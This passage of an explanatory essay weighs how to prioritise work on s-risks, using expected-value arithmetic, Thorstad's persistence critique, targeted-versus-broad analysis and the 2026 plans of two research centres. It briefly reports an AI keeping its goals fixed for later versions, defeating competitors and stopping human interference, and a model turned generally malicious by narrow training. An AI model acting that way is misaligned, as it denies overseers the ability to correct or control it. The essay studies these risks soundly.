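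Somebody who believes that happy lives are very valuable may reply that this gives too much power to the victims of an unlikely future. Almost everything we do exposes somebody to a tiny risk they haven't agreed to, and Knutsson himself accepts a little extra danger to pedestrians. He also doubts that positive value exists, though he says his analysis doesn't depend on this. His principles give us a reason to hesitate before taking such risks, but they don't provide a number to use in the formula.

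They also apply to actions more than to scenarios. If we could prevent either C or D, Knutsson's distinction between pure benefits and the relief of suffering wouldn't help us choose between them, because preventing either would reduce suffering. The distinction matters when a project makes one of them more likely. A project that prevents C but adds a small chance of D is like the drive to the hospital, whereas one that creates happy lives and adds the same chance of D is like speeding for pleasure.

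## How does a ranking of scenarios become a ranking of things to work on?

Preventing C would reduce expected suffering fifty times as much as preventing B, but real projects only change the probability of either scenario a little. A donor deciding where to send the next thousand dollars therefore has to ask how much difference the money would make in each scenario.

Baumann describes the ideal method in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* For every possible project, we estimate how much suffering it would prevent in each scenario, weight these amounts by the scenarios' probabilities, and add them up. Let *pᵢ* and *Mᵢ* be scenario *i*'s probability and magnitude without the project, and *pᵢ′* and *Mᵢ′* the same quantities with it. The project then prevents

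Σ (*pᵢMᵢ* − *pᵢ′Mᵢ′*)

units of expected suffering, and we should choose whichever project prevents the most per unit of effort.

Suppose a year of a researcher's time could lower either C's probability by one part in 100,000 or B's by one part in 1,000.

| Scenario | Expected suffering (units) | Share that one unit of effort removes | Suffering prevented (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
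| C | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

The researcher should work on B. B is the better choice if it is more than fifty times as tractable as C, and here it is a hundred times as tractable.

This holds only for the next unit of effort. People usually take the easiest opportunities first, so B will become less tractable as more people work on it. Once another year of work on B removes only one part in 2,000, it prevents 0.1 units, the same as a year of work on C. From then on, it makes sense to divide new effort between them.

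A project can also lower a scenario's magnitude. If somebody found a way to build C's digital minds so that they suffered half as intensely, that would prevent 5,000 expected units, as much as halving C's probability.

Baumann says the full calculation is often infeasible. Comparing five projects across four scenarios requires twenty estimates of effects on probability and up to twenty more of effects on magnitude, and these still leave out scenarios nobody has thought of. Each effect is a tiny difference between two numbers that nobody knows well. In the example, a year of work lowers C's probability from 1% to 0.99999%, a change no survey of experts could detect.

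People therefore use shortcuts. Baumann thinks a rule such as "focus on the worst cases" can make sense, but he also says there is as much reason to focus on tractable scenarios as on those with a lot of suffering.

### Tractability and neglectedness

Baumann calls an s-risk influenceable if someone could in principle do something to prevent it, however hard that would be in practice. Suffering in unreachable parts of the universe is non-influenceable, except that on some theories of decision-making we might affect those regions if our decisions are correlated with decisions made there. This distinction removes some scenarios from the list but doesn't help rank the rest, because a scenario that one law could prevent and a scenario that all of humanity could barely affect are both influenceable.

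The worst scenarios may also be the hardest to change. Baumann suggests that some may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent. For instance, if a tyrant controlled many star systems, people outside the government might be unable to help the victims.

I think this is a better reason to expect that we couldn't help once such a scenario had begun than that we couldn't prevent it. It may be no harder to prevent than other scenarios.

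DiGiovanni gives some reasons for optimism about preventing s-risks. A wonderful future requires many things to go right at once, whereas a huge increase in suffering may depend on something fairly simple that people could block. Similarly, it may be very hard to align an AI system, meaning to make it reliably do what its designers intend, but easier to steer it away from spite or destructive conflict. These arguments compare preventing s-risks with other ways to improve the future, so we can't use them to judge whether D is more tractable than B.

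A simple model shows how much neglectedness can matter. If progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, each newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there. 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. In this model, a person who joins a field of 50 contributes about a hundred times as much as one who joins an equally tractable field of 5,000, which could make up for a hundredfold difference in expected suffering.

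80,000 Hours nevertheless focuses more on human extinction, partly because it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely. It adds that this is hard to know because so few people have studied the question.

Counting only people who say they work on s-risks can make a problem look more neglected than it is. DiGiovanni points out that reducing political polarisation may help to prevent s-risks, but many people already work on it because they want better government. Someone who joins them to prevent s-risks gets no hundredfold advantage just because few others share that motive. A problem may also be neglected because people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

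### Effects that last

Many s-risks could begin centuries from now, so a project that starts today has to change something that will still matter then. DiGiovanni, following MacAskill, says the change must be contingent, meaning it wouldn't happen without action now, and persistent, meaning later events won't easily reverse it. A law against mistreating digital minds wouldn't be contingent if parliament was about to pass it anyway, and it wouldn't be persistent if the next government repealed it.

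Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people who calculate the value of preventing extinction often overlook persistence. One claim he criticizes is Bostrom's that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, given the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth over the next billion years.

A millionth of a percentage point sounds tiny, but Bostrom's figure has to refer to the risk over the whole billion years. If the risk is *r* in every century, the risk over *N* centuries is

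1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century, *r*, can be no higher than about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century. So Bostrom's small change would require lowering the risk to about a hundred-thousandth of its present level and keeping it there, although no generation can do much to make later ones do the same.

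Thorstad also reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. The table uses their highest estimate of that risk, 2% per century.

| What we assume | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| The reduction is permanent, and we ignore all other risks | $0.125 |
| The reduction is permanent, and the total risk of extinction is 20% per century | $50 |
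| The reduction lasts for one century, and the total risk is 20% per century | $250 |

Other risks matter because people who escape a pandemic may die in another catastrophe soon afterwards. Thorstad uses about $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 20%, the programme beats this benchmark if the reduction is permanent, but not if it lasts only a century.

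Thorstad models only extinction, but temporary effects raise the same problem for suffering risks. Suppose C is equally likely to begin in any of the next 1,000 centuries and would be equally bad whenever it began. A project that permanently lowers the risk by 1% prevents 100 of C's 10,000 expected units. If the effect wears off after a century, the project prevents only 0.1 units. Someone who ignores how long the effect lasts could therefore overestimate the project's value a thousandfold.

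Background risk also matters here, since a civilisation that dies out stops causing suffering. With a constant 20% chance of extinction per century, a terrible future would last five centuries on average, far less than a billion years. But a civilisation spread across many star systems might be much harder to destroy than ours, so today's risk may be of little use in estimating how long its victims would suffer.

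Thorstad's third complaint is that people confuse how many lives a region could hold with how many it will hold. He cites a projection, based on falling birth rates, that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. He thinks digital minds programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. If he is right, scenarios with digital victims should move up the ranking relative to those with human victims.

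A temporary effort can still have a lasting effect if the world is about to enter a state it will not leave for a very long time. This is why people who work on s-risks are interested in lock-in. If C depends entirely on which values gain permanent power this century, a campaign that lowers its probability by 1% prevents all 100 units, even if the campaign is later forgotten.

Advanced AI is one possible cause of lock-in. DiGiovanni explains that an AI judges plans by its current goals, so it has a reason to ensure that later versions of itself keep those goals. If it could also defeat its competitors and stop humans from interfering, the goals might last indefinitely. Settling space could have a similar effect, because civilisations in distant star systems might be unable to coordinate on anything.

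Thorstad discusses a similar assumption about extinction, the Time of Perils hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He thinks people who believe today's risk is high need this assumption to show that reducing that risk has astronomical value, and he doubts it is true. An argument from lock-in has the same weakness. If the decisive moment is a thousand years away, most of what we achieve now may have worn off by then. Even if it is near, it may be very hard, as DiGiovanni admits, to tell which lasting states are more prone to s-risks, or to stop the world from drifting into a bad one.

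### Targeted and broad work

Someone who wants to prevent C could study the steps that lead to it and try to block one of them. DiGiovanni calls this a targeted approach. A broad approach tries to improve conditions that matter in many scenarios, including ones nobody has imagined. Most projects are somewhere in between.

Broad work often aims at risk factors, which disaster planners define as conditions that make a disaster more likely or more harmful without being disasters themselves. A weak government, for example, may respond badly to an earthquake. *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann, 2019) lists advanced technology, too little effort to prevent s-risks, inadequate security and law enforcement, and polarised or diverging values.

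Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with just one, because a society that works well in other respects can partly make up for a single problem. For example, if technology is advanced and few people care about suffering, but politics produces fair compromises, those few people could still achieve a lot.

Suppose each additional factor multiplies expected suffering by ten, from 1 unit with one factor to 1,000 with all four. In a world with all four, removing any one of them prevents 900 units, so we should work on whichever is easiest to remove. That probably isn't advanced technology, because many people want it for other reasons.

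Vinding argues in his essay on heavy tails for the Center for Reducing Suffering that even if a few terrible scenarios account for most expected suffering, targeted work isn't necessarily the best choice. Broad work may do less about the very worst scenarios and still prevent more suffering overall, because it also reduces suffering from other scenarios.

We can work out when this happens. Say the worst scenarios hold a share *s* of all expected suffering. A given amount of targeted effort reduces the suffering in those scenarios by a fraction *n*, and the same amount of broad effort reduces the suffering in every scenario by a fraction *b*. Broad work prevents more if

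*b* > *s* × *n*.

If the worst scenarios account for 60% of expected suffering, broad work reduces expected suffering more than targeted work does, as long as it is more than 60% as effective against those scenarios. In the original table, scenario C alone accounts for 89%, so broad work would have to be more than 89% as effective against it, which is much harder to achieve.

The requirement becomes easier to meet again if we aren't sure which scenario is the worst. Suppose there are ten scenarios, and if we knew all the relevant facts, one would account for 90% of expected suffering and the other nine would share the rest equally. If our best guess at the worst one has a 30% chance of being right, work targeted at that guess reaches, on average, 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 1.1%, or about 28% of the total. To do better than targeted work, broad work then needs to be only a little more than 28% as effective.

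Vinding compares choosing what to work on to trying to draw the longest of a hundred tickets while knowing little about their lengths. He also thinks we are likely to be overconfident, since people tend to act on the hypothesis they find most plausible as if the others were false. Researching priorities and building a larger community can correct such mistakes, and may also reveal easy ways to prevent many kinds of suffering.

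Broad work changes more things at once, which gives it more ways to backfire, and Vinding doesn't claim that it always prevents more suffering. DiGiovanni's examples include persuading people to care about more kinds of beings. Future people who value such beings might create enormous numbers of them, and some might have miserable lives. Promoting the view that suffering matters most could provoke opponents to promote other values, or encourage people to take reckless actions that they wrongly expect to reduce suffering.

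Targeted work can backfire too. DiGiovanni doubts that AI alignment research reliably reduces s-risks, although it could prevent an uncontrolled AI from running vast numbers of suffering simulations. Alignment could also help a cruel dictator control a powerful AI. An AI whose goals almost match human values may be more dangerous than one whose goals are unrelated to them, because its goals involve suffering and a small error could make it increase suffering. A similar reversal happened at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model produce as many poorly rated outputs as possible when it was meant to avoid them.

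He considers research on preventing conflict between AI systems a safer choice. But he thinks it is unclear whether uncertainty favours targeted or broad work overall, since a targeted project depends more on a particular account of how the future will go.

The formula above still works if *b* and *n* are net effects. Suppose a broad campaign has a 60% chance of lowering expected suffering by one part in 1,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers expected suffering by one part in 5,000, a fifth of what it would achieve if it were certain to help.

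Other people's reactions also matter. If one group lobbies against settling space to prevent s-risks and another lobbies for it, their efforts may largely cancel out. DiGiovanni points out that both could do better by agreeing to pursue their goals in ways that do less harm to each other's. The group that wants to prevent s-risks might, for example, accept settlement in return for strong protections for any sentient beings that settlers create.

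### What the two main organisations work on

The Center on Long-Term Risk mostly does targeted work on AI. It once published *Open Research Questions*, a ranked list of research topics with priority scores out of ten. One topic with the top score was whether AI that humans control would cause more or less suffering than AI they don't control. The Center now marks the list as out of date.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's goal for 2025 was to become a leader in one area of research likely to matter for s-risks. Its *2025 Plans* named three candidates: how language models develop different personalities, how they behave in long interactions with each other, and how AI assistants could help with research on strategy. The Center said it would choose by tractability, how well each topic suited its team, and opportunities to work with others. It also considered how neglected the work was. It expected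 AI companies to build excellent engineering assistants anyway, but to pay less attention to assistants for conceptual research.

Doubts about whether the work helps led to a change of leadership at the Center. Jesse Clifton, its executive director, wrote in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) that he had increasingly come to believe we are clueless about whether efforts to reduce s-risks increase or decrease total expected suffering. The Center's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

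His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but decided to continue. They acknowledged that the "low absolute likelihood" of the outcomes they want to prevent makes it harder to find projects that reliably help. Eliminating a scenario with a one-in-a-million probability barely changes the overall risk, so a small side effect on a likelier scenario could outweigh the benefit.

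By December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had settled on three lines of work for 2026, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). One is about malicious personalities in AI. Researchers have found that a language model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious in general, and the Center is studying what causes this and how to prevent it. It has also tested whether training AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful.

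Another line of work is about bargaining between AI systems. A safe Pareto improvement is a way of delegating decisions, for instance to AI systems, that leaves every side better off by its own standards than the default would. For example, developers might train an AI to care about some worthless object as much as it cares about people, so that anyone who wants to threaten the AI will target the object instead of people. Nobody gets hurt if they carry out the threat. The Center wants to turn this research into practical requests to AI companies, but it is studying cases in which promoting safe Pareto improvements could undermine them.

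The remaining line of research, which the Center calls strategic readiness, is about when to act on the other two. Its researchers look for ways the work could backfire and for developments that would show it is time to intervene. In effect, they are checking whether the *b* or *n* in the formula is positive before they try to increase it.

The Center for Reducing Suffering works more broadly. Its *Strategic plan* lists three areas of research: ethical views that give priority to reducing suffering, s-risks, and how to choose between causes. The center says it remains agnostic about how best to influence advanced AI because it doesn't know whether, when or in what form such AI will arrive. It therefore avoids concentrating on particular scenarios, such as a rapid takeover by a single system.

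The Center for Reducing Suffering puts much of its effort into developing ideas and building a stable community, to better equip later generations to reduce suffering. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists the Center's aims for 2026, which include an introductory fellowship, new research, a book by Vinding, and more events. This approach depends less on predicting how s-risks will happen, but it works only if the community and its values last.

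Neither the Center on Long-Term Risk nor the Center for Reducing Suffering gives a probability for any s-risk in its plans for 2026. In the forum discussion *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks?*, one commenter said they knew of no public estimates for ranking s-risks, but that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk considered conflict between advanced AI systems the most worrying. The Center for Reducing Suffering comes closest to stating numbers in a chart, updated in December 2025, that shows how it expects its work to reduce suffering and gives a confidence level for each step. A donor choosing between the two organisations still can't tell how much they disagree about the probability of a conflict between AI systems, or how much they disagree about whether anyone can do much to prevent one.
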